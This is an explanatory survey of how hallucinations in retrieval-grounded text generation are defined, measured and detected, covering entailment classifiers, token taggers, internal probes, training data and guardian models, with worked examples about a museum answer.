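# Detecting hallucinations in grounded text generation, and whether they can be eliminated

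## Grounded generation and what counts as a hallucination

In grounded generation, a language model produces text that should rest only on a supplied source, such as a summary of a report or an answer taken from a product manual. A hallucination in this setting is a statement in the output that the source does not support. Because people often read the output instead of the source, engineers build detectors that compare the two and flag unsupported statements. "Hallucination" is also used more loosely for anything false that a language model produces, so a figure about hallucination means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

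### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the model draws one word at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the next word. (The real units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The text that a user types in, called a prompt, is the beginning that the model continues. Questions yield answers because answers tend to follow questions in the text that the model learned from.

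The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Each time it predicts the wrong token, they adjust its parameters, the numbers inside its network, to make the right token more likely. The parameters come to encode a great deal of information about the world, which researchers call parametric knowledge or, more loosely, the model's memory. No step in pretraining checks whether a sentence is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe it as optimising plausibility rather than correctness. Later training pushes models towards accurate answers but only partly succeeds.

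Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a model with facts when it answers a question. A search component finds passages relevant to the question, and the system places them in the prompt, often with an instruction to use nothing else. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) credits the method to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. The passages become part of the text that the generator, the model that writes the answer, continues. This makes an answer that agrees with them more likely, but not certain.

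### Why an answer can depart from its source

In an invented example, a visitor asks about a museum, and the search component returns a passage saying that the museum opened in 1974, charges 12 euros with free entry for children under 6, and is closed on Mondays. The generator answers that the museum opened in 1974, costs 12 euros for everyone, holds ship models, and is open on Tuesdays. Although the whole passage was in the prompt, the answer drops the exception for children and adds a collection that is not in the passage.

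The ship models may come from memory. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) ran models with and without the retrieved text and compared the resulting word scores layer by layer. They report that some components in the deeper layers overwrite information from the context with information memorised in training. Correcting the internal signals at those layers made outputs more faithful in question answering and summarisation, which supports this explanation.

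A generator could lose the exception even without a competing memory. According to *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a generator may ignore, distort or overgeneralise from relevant text, and "for everyone" clearly overgeneralises. Better search would not have helped, because the search had already found the right passage.

Training examples can also teach a model to add information that its source doesn't support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied systems that compress a BBC article into one sentence. These systems learn by imitating summaries written by journalists, so the study had annotators check those too. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word as lacking support in the article. The journalists presumably didn't make these details up. Each "summary" in the dataset is the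 sentence that introduces the article, and it often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

An answer can be wrong because its source is misleading. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes models that follow a misleading passage instead of using their parametric knowledge. The resulting answer is factually wrong, but it is not a hallucination in grounded generation because it agrees with the passage.

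### Claims and support

The first step in checking an answer is to split it into claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately. A workable rule from *RankJudge* (2026), a system for generating test conversations, is to extract specific numbers, named entities, mechanisms, statements of cause and effect, and attributions, and to skip filler and hedges. A claim is clearly supported when the source entails it, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim, even if the wording differs. The museum answer contains four claims.

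| Claim in the answer | Matching content in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1974 | Opened in 1974 | Supported |
| Costs 12 euros for everyone | 12 euros, free for children under 6 | Contradicted |
| Holds ship models | None | Not mentioned |
| Open on Tuesdays | Closed on Mondays | Arguable |

The first three verdicts match labels that annotators used in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026). Another label, "supplementary", covers remarks with no bearing on the question, such as a note that the answer reflects the writer's understanding of the article. These remarks count as faithful.

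*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as a claim that the source contradicts, and an extrinsic one as a claim that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Most later work follows these definitions. Maynez and colleagues, whose 2020 paper the survey draws on, used slightly different ones, in which an intrinsic error misuses material from the document and an extrinsic error brings in material from outside it. One of their systems wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article named Khan only as a likely rival in the race for mayor. They classed this as intrinsic because both the man and the office appear in the article. Under the survey's definitions it could just as well be extrinsic, because the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. Counts of the two types from different papers therefore do not always measure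 the same thing.

The claim about Tuesday is harder to classify. Most readers would infer from a notice naming one closing day that the museum opens on the others, and the *RankJudge* rules count reasonable inferences as grounded. The guidelines from Chen and colleagues also allow conclusions that an annotator can reach by reasoning from the text. But the passage does not strictly entail the claim, because the museum could also close on Tuesdays without making the passage false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the label "questionable" for claims that some people would consider hallucinations and others would not. Such claims are one source of disagreement among annotators.

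Many tests then combine the verdicts on claims into one verdict on the whole answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fails a response if a single informative claim in it lacks grounding. By that rule the museum answer fails, however the claim about Tuesday is judged. A hallucination rate can therefore differ greatly depending on whether it counts claims or answers. In this example, half the claims are clearly unsupported, but the failure rate by answer is 100%.

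### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with the source, and factuality is agreement with the world. A claim can have either one without the other. If the museum does hold ship models, the third claim is true but unfaithful. The first claim would be faithful but false if the passage has the year wrong and the museum opened in 1976. Bao and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the sentence "water is odorless" is a hallucination because the passage says that water has a smell.

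Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, attribute much of the confusion in the field to tests that don't state their standard of truth. In their example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call this a hallucination, while a researcher in open question answering might not. They propose that every test state three things: the reference it uses to judge claims, how much of that reference the model can see, and how to settle conflicts between sources of information. In the simplest grounded case, the reference is the source, the model sees all of it, and the source overrides the model's memory.

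Their formal definition, however, is narrower than the usual one. Each claim is true, false or unknown against the reference, and an output counts as a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. The claim about the ship models would probably be unknown, so it would not count. It would count in the summarisation tradition and in most of the datasets used to test detectors. The broader definition seems more useful for grounded work, because an unsupported claim fails a reader who wanted only what the passage contains.

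Researchers also disagree about whether true additions do any harm. Maynez and colleagues defended them, arguing that background knowledge can make a summary richer. Jacovi and colleagues rule them out and prompt the model to rely only on the supplied document. FaithBench has a "benign" label for unsupported claims that a reader would accept or welcome. Evidence from 2020 favoured the strict rule, since more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues examined were false. Newer models may add better material. In FaithBench, benign additions were the worst fault in 21% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, though the passages were chosen for their difficulty. Even if additions have improved, there is a practical argument for the strict rule, because a detector that has only the source and the answer cannot determine whether an unsupported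 claim is true.

A faithful answer can still be unhelpful. "The museum charges for admission" would pass any check against the passage without helping the user. For this reason, Jacovi and colleagues first disqualify responses that fail to address the user's request, and count them as inaccurate in the final score.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain at least one unsupported claim. A detector correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

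| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 / 170, or 0.47. Recall is the share of bad answers that the detector flags: 80 / 100, or 0.80. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.59

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A detector that flagged every answer would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, while F1 is 0.18.

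Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on bad answers, 0.80, and its accuracy on good answers, 810 / 900 or 0.90, which gives 0.85. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is higher here at 0.89, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.90. That detector's balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as random guessing.

When most responses in a test set are good, plain accuracy can favor a judge that passes most of the bad ones. Jacovi and colleagues used such a set, with human labels, to test several prompts for LLM judges, which are general language models asked to decide whether a response is grounded. With one prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an accuracy of 85% but passed 89% of the bad responses, which works out to a balanced accuracy of about 55%. With another prompt, its accuracy fell to 78%, but it passed only 21% of the bad responses,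 which works out to a balanced accuracy of 78%.

F1 and balanced accuracy can also differ widely for the same detector, as 0.59 and 0.85 do here. F1 ignores the 810 good answers that the detector correctly passed, and it falls as bad answers become rarer, even if the detector's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same. The invented figures are fairly close to real ones. On RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with human labels, Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 0.48, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.62 for an LLM judge.

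### Catching errors and abolishing them

If an operator withholds every answer that the detector flags, users see 830 answers, of which 20 are bad. This lowers the share of bad answers that users see from 10% to 2.4%, but it also withholds 90 good answers. The generator still produces bad answers at the same rate. Researchers study how far detectors can improve on these figures by building detectors and comparing their results with human judgments.

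Researchers have also studied, partly through mathematics, whether anyone could build a generator that never produces the 100 bad answers. Kalai and colleagues prove lower bounds on pretrained models' errors that hold even when the training text contains no mistakes. They nonetheless attribute hallucination to training objectives and to tests that reward guessing, rather than to an inherent defect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A model asked what the museum holds could reply, without making any unsupported claim, that the passage gives no information about the collection.

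Proofs of this kind need care when applied to grounded generation. One of Kalai and colleagues' leading examples is a person's birthday that appears once or never in the training text, so the model has little or nothing to recall. The museum's opening year, by contrast, is in the prompt. A limit on what a model can know from memory does not by itself show that the model must miscopy a date it was given.

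## Classifiers trained to compare a claim with its source

The smallest detectors take a source and a claim and return a score for how well the source supports the claim. Most have between 100 million and 800 million parameters, far fewer than the generators they check, so an operator can run one on every answer. They return only a score, without the written reasons that a generative checker can give.

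### Entailment classifiers and long documents

These detectors grew out of natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns probabilities to three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Neutral means that the premise neither establishes the hypothesis nor rules it out. If the premise is that the museum closes on Mondays, "the museum is open on Mondays" is a contradiction and "the museum holds ship models" is neutral. In grounded generation both claims would count as unsupported, so many detectors merge the contradiction and neutral labels.

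The classifier is usually an encoder, a network such as BERT or its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa. An encoder converts each token into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens before and after it, whereas a generator can use only the tokens before. Developers join the premise and the hypothesis into one input, so that the encoder can relate words in one to words in the other, and add a final layer that outputs the three probabilities. They train the classifier on sentence pairs that people have labelled, such as the 570,000 pairs in SNLI, a standard collection.

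Researchers first applied NLI classifiers to summaries unchanged, treating the whole document as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) report in *SummaC* that one such attempt did barely better than guessing. They attribute this to a mismatch in length, because the classifiers had been trained on single sentences. In their pilot tests, the classifiers failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. A classifier also erred on a short example, in which a four-sentence source does not support the last of three summary sentences. It gave entailment a probability of 0.91 when it received both texts whole, but never more than 0.04 when it received the last summary sentence with each source sentence in turn.

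Many encoders also accept at most 512 tokens for the source and claim combined. Anything beyond that limit never reaches the classifier. If the missing text includes the sentence that supports the claim, the claim will look unsupported.

### Scoring the source in pieces

Laban and colleagues kept the NLI classifier but changed its input. Their method, SummaC, splits the source into M sentences and the summary into N sentences, then runs the classifier on every pair of one source sentence and one summary sentence. For the example above, this produces the following entailment probabilities.

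| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The method then pools the table into one score. If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, the score is

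score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

The method takes the maximum because a claim needs support from only one place in the source. It then averages the scores of the summary's sentences, which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

The average score of 0.67 looks respectable even though one sentence in three is unsupported. The longer the text, the less a single bad sentence lowers the average. Laban and colleagues handled this by using labelled examples to choose a cut-off for each dataset. Taking the minimum sentence score would give 0.04 here, which suits the rule that one ungrounded claim fails the whole answer. But then one wrong score from the classifier would be enough to fail a sound answer.

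Using the maximum also makes errors more likely with a long source, because one spuriously high probability is enough to pass a bad sentence and the classifier has more chances to assign one. A second version of SummaC therefore uses every probability in the column. It sorts the probabilities for each summary sentence into 50 equal bins, counts how many fall in each, and passes the counts through a small trained layer with one weight per bin. With so few weights to learn, 10,000 training examples were enough. However, a user can no longer trace a low score to particular sentences in the source.

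Splitting the source so finely can also separate facts that a claim combines. If a summary says that the museum opened in 1974 and closes on Mondays, but the source gives these facts in different sentences, neither sentence entails the whole claim. Laban and colleagues tried larger blocks and found that their classifiers worked best with one or two source sentences at a time, so the benefit of short inputs outweighed this loss.

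AlignScore, a 2023 detector, uses much longer pieces. It cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, scores each sentence against each chunk, and pools the results with the same maximum and mean (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) describes a Russian version that overlaps the chunks and cuts at sentence boundaries, so a cut is less likely to split the evidence. A chunk of 350 tokens is far longer than an NLI premise, so AlignScore's developers trained a RoBERTa encoder on seven kinds of task, including question answering, fact verification and summarisation. They converted all 4.7 million training examples into the same format of a context, a claim and a label.

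*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) still uses this kind of pooling. It splits sources into chunks of at most 300 words and keeps the chunk for which entailment probability minus contradiction probability is highest. Unlike most earlier work, it counts a contradiction as evidence against the claim but a neutral verdict as no evidence either way. When the verdict is neutral, the result depends on other signals, such as whether the generator repeats the claim when it answers again.

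In *RAGulator*, Chenailler, Poey and colleagues (2024) built a detector for a bank that wanted to run everything on its own machines. It is a DeBERTa encoder that outputs the probability that a sentence is "out of context", their term for unsupported. They split long sources into windows that fit the 512-token limit along with the sentence, and take the lowest probability over all windows, so one supportive window is enough to clear the sentence. Each sentence gets its own verdict, with no averaging over the answer. They also trained two simpler classifiers on hand-designed measurements, such as the share of the sentence's words that appear in the source, but these needed more text preparation and ran more slowly than the encoder.

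### HHEM and its single score

Vectara, a company that sells RAG systems, makes the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which scores a whole response against a whole source in one pass. Vectara's page *hallucination evaluation model* describes the first version as a DeBERTa encoder trained on NLI data and then on pairs from three datasets labeled for factual consistency: FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS. Scores range from 0 (a hallucination) to 1 (consistent with the source), and a score below 0.5 indicates a likely hallucination.

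In one of the page's examples, the source describes a skateboarder on a red bridge, the response changes the bridge to blue, and the score is 0.0002. In another, the source describes a man buying a drink in a bar, and a response about a bloke swigging alcohol at a pub scores 0.61. Buying a drink does not strictly entail drinking it, but most readers would make the inference, and the response passes the 0.5 cut-off. An operator who wants a stricter standard can raise the cut-off, but this will also flag more good answers.

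The first HHEM could take only 512 tokens. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that version 2.0, from April 2024, removed this limit, and it illustrates version 2.1's improvement with a summary of a passage about the film *Boyhood*. The summary names a director and writers, but the passage does not. The first open version scored the summary 0.98, and version 2.1 scored it 0.26. The vendor chose this single example, but it is useful because the added names fit the topic and one is the film's real director, so a classifier that responds mainly to similarity of topic would pass them.

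The company also released a free version, HHEM-2.1-Open. Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a repackaged copy, documents how it works. The source and the response go into a fixed prompt, and an encoder from FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model, processes them. A final layer produces two numbers at the first token position, z₀ for inconsistent and z₁ for consistent, and a softmax function turns them into a probability:

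score = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

A classifier that can accept a long source may not judge it well. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* notes that T5 was pretrained mostly on short sequences, and that the commercial HHEM-2.3 has a newer base model with a much longer context window. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) discloses that HHEM-2.1-Open was trained on the training portion of RAGTruth, among other datasets, but keeps the remaining details confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot fully determine how much a given test resembles the model's training data.

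### MiniCheck and claims that need several sentences

A classifier can be given the whole source and still miss an error in a claim that combines several facts. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of an interview summary which says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. One of the four facts in this sentence, that experts disagree about the weather, is wrong. The expert in the interview accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. To find the error, a detector has to separate the facts and combine remarks from different parts of the conversation. Standard NLI data contains few examples that require either step.

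MiniCheck addressed this with new training data, made in two ways. The first starts from a claim and creates documents for it. Suppose part of the claim is that Anna entered the museum for free.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when combined, such as "Anna is five" and "The museum admits children under 6 free".
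3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words but does not state the conclusions. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences, say the one about Anna's age. The developers keep it as an unsupported example if a further check by GPT-4 finds that the remaining sentence and the other facts in the claim do not establish the missing fact.
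5. They recombine the facts into shorter claims and label each one against each document.

As a result, the same claim appears with a document that supports it and with a very similar document that does not. The classifier cannot learn the label from the claim's wording alone, and it gets a low loss only if it detects that the sentence is missing.

Documents made this way can be artificial, so the second method starts from documents that people wrote. The developers split each document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in a sentence. They then delete the chunk's sentences one at a time and label each fact in the summary as supported or unsupported, depending on whether the rest of the chunk still supports it. They also compare each summary with the other two chunks, because a document often repeats its main points in different words.

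The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI dataset, choosing pairs that earlier classifiers had mislabeled. They merged ANLI's contradiction and neutral labels into "unsupported". They used all 35,000 examples to train a DeBERTa encoder and the 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 model. A sentence counts as supported if its score exceeds 0.5 for at least one source document.

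This last step assumes that one document is enough to support each claim. If one retrieved document gives Anna's age and another gives the admission rule, neither supports the claim by itself. The developers suggest joining documents in such cases. The developers also assume that each sentence makes sense alone, but "It holds ship models" only does so if an earlier step replaces "it" with "the museum".

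### Labelling every token

In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a detector that scores each token of the answer, so a reader can see which words to distrust, which a sentence score doesn't show. The detector takes the source, question and answer as one sequence. Its encoder is ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so most retrieved passages fit without chunking or pooling.

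The training labels come from RAGTruth, in which people marked the unsupported stretches of about 18,000 answers. One marked answer says that the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%" of the data, where the source says the lowest 75% or the highest 25%. The tokens in that phrase get the label 1 and the supported tokens around them get 0. For each answer token t, the model outputs a probability pₜ that the token is unsupported, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

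loss = −Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

Here yₜ is the label, and the sum covers only the tokens of the answer, because the source and question tokens are evidence and have no labels. They still influence the probabilities through the encoder. A marked token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1.

LettuceDetect flags spans by joining neighbouring tokens whose probabilities exceed 0.5. This suits the task because unsupported tokens tend to occur together. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports 13,277 unsupported spans in RAGTruth, with a median length of five tokens. The next token was unsupported 90% of the time after an unsupported token, but only 0.6% of the time after a supported one. An isolated flag is therefore often a false alarm, and a short gap in a run of flags is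 often a miss. A fixed cut-off ignores neighbouring tokens, so it would split a run with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 into two spans. Some newer detectors smooth the sequence first, so that each token's label depends partly on its neighbours.

Several later models use the same method. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) applies it to three encoders that handle Turkish. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes extensions to other encoders and adds Danish and Icelandic. ZaandaTeika's undated model page, *raghal-modernbert-large-en-v1*, describes RAGHal, which uses the larger ModernBERT and its full window of 8,192 tokens.

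The detectors may work less well on sources that fill the long window, because neither model was trained on sources close to 8,000 tokens long. Kovács and Recski trained with a maximum of 4,096 tokens, and the longest example they found in RAGTruth had 2,632. RAGHal trained on the same RAGTruth prompts and answers. An operator with sources near 8,000 tokens would need to test the detector on them.

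### The museum answer in both designs

The museum answer shows how the two designs differ. Suppose it has four sentences. A sentence classifier scores each sentence for support, while a token tagger gives each word a probability of being unsupported. The numbers below are invented.

| Sentence in the answer | Support score | Words the tagger puts above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1974. | 0.98 | None |
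| The museum costs 12 euros for everyone. | 0.08 | "for everyone" |
| The museum holds ship models. | 0.02 | "holds ship models" |
| The museum is open on Tuesdays. | 0.55 | None |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags the second and third sentences, and the arguable claim about Tuesdays only just passes. A SummaC-style mean gives the whole answer 0.41, so the answer fails too. But if the generator had added two more correct sentences, each scoring 0.98, the mean would rise to 0.60 and the answer would pass with the same two errors.

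If the generator had put all four claims in a single sentence, a sentence classifier could at best reject the whole sentence, without showing that the opening year was right. The tagger's output would hardly change. In the second claim, the tagger could leave "12 euros" unmarked, since the price is in the source, and mark only the words that contradict free entry for children under 6.

If the answer had been just "The museum costs 12 euros", the tagger would have a harder task, because the missing exception has no tokens to mark. Errors in how words relate are hard to tag for a similar reason. Kaman's example is "The fire was extinguished by the crew", which can be wrong even if every word in it appears in the source, because someone else may have put out the fire. A tagger has to spread this one error over several words that each look correct. Kaman's own detector scores the links between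 pairs of words instead.

### Probes inside the generator

The detectors above all work from text, while a probe uses numbers from inside the generator as it writes. The generator processes each token through a stack of layers, and after each layer the token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer uses. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among those tokens, and the weights show where its information comes from.

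Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a probe from the attention weights alone. They reasoned that a generator is more likely to hallucinate when it attends mostly to its own recent words and little to the source. For each head and each new token, they compute the average weight per source token, A(context), and the average weight per token written so far, A(new). The lookback ratio is

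LR = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

If an attention head gives a total weight of 0.4 to a source of 200 tokens and 0.6 to the 100 tokens of the answer so far, the average weights per token are 0.002 and 0.006, so the ratio is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.006) = 0.25. Averaging prevents a long source from getting a high ratio merely because it has more tokens.

Llama-2-7B, the generator in the main experiments, has 1,024 heads, each of which produces one ratio per token. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a span and give the averages to a logistic regression, which has one weight per head and outputs the probability that the span is faithful. If no spans are marked, they use windows of eight tokens. They also apply the trained regression to Llama-2-13B by fitting a linear map from its 1,600 heads to the original 1,024, though this loses some accuracy. *LEMON* (2026), a more recent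 method based on attention maps, is meant to monitor models it was not trained on.

A head can attend to the right passage without the information reaching the answer. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) examined the same Llama-2-7B model in *ReDeEP* and concluded that hallucinations came mainly from the model losing information its heads had already picked up, and less from heads ignoring the source. Attention weights do not directly show this loss, so ReDeEP uses two other measurements.

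The external context score measures how much the output reflects the source. For each attention head, ReDeEP selects the 10% of source tokens with the highest attention weights, averages their last-layer hidden states, and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the hidden state of the token being written. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the model's memory contributes. ReDeEP calculates it at each layer's feed-forward network, a component that earlier research links to memorised facts. It converts the hidden states just before and just after this network into probability distributions over the vocabulary, then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. A large divergence means that the network changed the prediction substantially. ReDeEP averages each score over the response and enters the two averages as separate variables in a regression.

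On RAGTruth, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher external context scores, on average, in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. Parametric scores in the later layers were higher in hallucinated responses. To test whether these correlations were causal, Sun and colleagues added noise to the attention of heads that copy information and amplified the feed-forward networks they suspected of contributing to hallucination. Both changes disturbed the model's predictions on truthful responses more than the same changes to other components did. This supports Ma, Zhang and Nie's explanation for memory overriding context in the deeper layers, at least for a 2023 model.

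Token-level probes must account for source information that is already in the generated text. Once an answer says "the museum opened in 19", the source may have little direct effect on the next digits, because the preceding words already carry the information. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both the direct influence of the retrieved documents on a token and their indirect influence through preceding tokens. It then smooths the results, because unsupported tokens tend to occur in runs.

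Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, went a step further and trained the generator together with its detector. They attach a small three-layer network, the detection head, to the hidden state at a middle layer, where they found supported and unsupported tokens easiest to separate. The head outputs a probability of hallucination for each token. Training minimises

loss = L(next token) + λ × L(detection)

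where the first term is the usual loss for predicting text, the second is the cross-entropy on hallucination labels, and λ is 1. The detection loss also adjusts the generator, through small added sets of weights called LoRA adapters, so that its hidden states separate the two kinds of token more clearly.

The trained generator can report a risk for each token as it writes, and training also changes its answers. On test prompts from the paper's own dataset, the hallucination rate of Llama-2-7B fell from 57% to 13%. Half of those prompts contained no answer to the question, and the trained model declined to answer 45% of all prompts, so learning when to decline probably explains much of the improvement. The rate also fell on prompts that contained the answer.

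### What access each design needs

An operator using a commercial service usually receives only text. This rules out most probes, which need the generator's weights or at least its internal signals.

| Detector | Unit it scores | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, AlignScore | Sentences, pooled over the answer | Source and answer |
| HHEM | Whole response or single claim | Source and answer |
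| MiniCheck, RAGulator | Sentence | Source and answer |
| LettuceDetect, RAGHal | Token | Source, question and answer |
| Lookback Lens | Span or window of tokens | Attention weights |
| ReDeEP | Token, averaged over the response | Attention weights, hidden states and the layer that converts them into word probabilities |
| RAGognizer | Token | Hidden states and the ability to retrain the generator |

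If the generator is an open model, an operator can feed a finished answer back through it and compute the signals afterwards. Kaman does this to obtain token probabilities. If the generator is closed, the operator can use another model instead. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* takes its signals from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, whichever model wrote the answer. But these signals measure how improbable the text is under TinyLlama, and can't show whether the original generator used the source.

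### Human, synthetic and machine-labelled training data

A detector's architecture matters less if its training examples are unlike the errors it must detect. The closest match is human-annotated organic hallucinations, meaning those that a model produced without being asked to. LettuceDetect is trained entirely on such data. However, the data is expensive, and *MiniCheck* notes that most of it exists only as test sets. It also goes out of date. The answers in RAGTruth come from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and newer generators may make subtler mistakes.

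Synthetic errors are easy to produce, and their labels should be correct because the errors are introduced deliberately. SummaC's final layer was trained on 10,000 examples from a set in which rules altered correct summaries, for instance by negating a sentence. RAGulator's developers made unsupported examples by pairing the summary of one article with a different article. These mismatches are easy to detect because even the topic is usually wrong, and the developers acknowledge that training for finer errors would need sentences close in meaning to the source. They also used pairs from SNLI but dropped those labelled neutral, so the training data had few claims like the one about the ship models, which fits the topic but has no support in the source.

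Examples constructed to fit a label can also be mislabeled. To create wrong answers for AlignScore's training data, its developers hid the correct answer in a passage and had a language model fill the gap. Wang and colleagues found that many of the resulting answers were identical or close to the correct ones. They removed such cases, dropped several datasets, and got a better classifier from about a tenth of the data. They also found that AlignScore gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", and 0.02 to a correct claim that wrote "2,000 feet" as "2000 feet". To address this, they added synthetic data in which a language model changed names and numbers or rewrote them in equivalent forms.

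A third approach is to collect organic answers and have a strong model label them. Chuang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark hallucinated spans for Lookback Lens, and people agreed with it in 97% of the 70 summaries they checked. Ridder and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 18,492 responses about facts that became public after May 23, 2024, so that the generators could not have memorised those facts. One annotator checked 100 of the responses and largely agreed with the labels, but judged each response as a whole, so the check gives little evidence of whether the labels begin and end at the right tokens.

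In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) generate labels with explicit tests. They compare each name, number and noun phrase in an answer with the best-matching passage by wording, meaning and numerical value. They repeat the comparison after small changes, such as removing the strongest passage or the punctuation, to find superficial matches. They then mark entities with weak support and train a language model to reproduce the answer with the markers in place.

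RAGHal replaces the human labels in RAGTruth's training set with machine labels. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, marks unsupported spans, and a second pass with a stricter prompt removes doubtful marks. For summaries, an NLI classifier also removes the mark from any span that the source entails. These filters can only delete marks, so any unsupported span that the first pass misses is treated as supported in training. According to RAGHal's page, human labels were used only for evaluation, but the page also lists the human-labelled test set as the validation data used to decide when to stop training. The human labels therefore influenced the model somewhat, and its results on that test set are probably slightly too high.

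None of these public datasets closely resembles the text that a particular company's system handles. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024), in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, worked with customer service conversations from four large brands, in which many sentences are small talk or questions that no source could support or contradict. They trained small encoders on a new dataset and found that adding even a little data from the intended setting to public datasets helped. The later version of *RAGulator* (Poey, Liu and Zhong, 2025) also tests its detectors on credit policies and sustainability reports from banking, since a detector trained on news articles may not transfer to them.

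## Guardian models and language models used as judges

A classifier makes only the comparison it was trained to make, so a new definition of error usually requires new labels and more training. A generative language model can instead take the definition from its prompt, which lets an operator change the test by rewriting a sentence. The model can also give reasons for its verdict. A guardian model is a language model fine-tuned for this work, whereas an LLM judge works from the prompt alone. Both cost more to run than the small encoders. Another objection to both is that a language model may miss the mistakes of a model similar to it.

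### Granite Guardian's prompt

IBM's Granite Guardian screens both users' prompts and a generator's replies. It checks for harmful content, such as violence or attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and for several kinds of hallucination. The newest version, 4.1, appeared in April 2026. IBM made it by fine-tuning Granite 4.1 8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters.

Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page from a company whose software runs models on a user's own computer, describes the prompt. The operator adds a block of text to the end of the conversation, with three parts:

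1. An instruction either to reason step by step before scoring or to score at once.
2. A criterion, which is a definition in ordinary English.
3. A fixed rule to answer "yes" if the assistant's last message meets the criterion and "no" if it does not.

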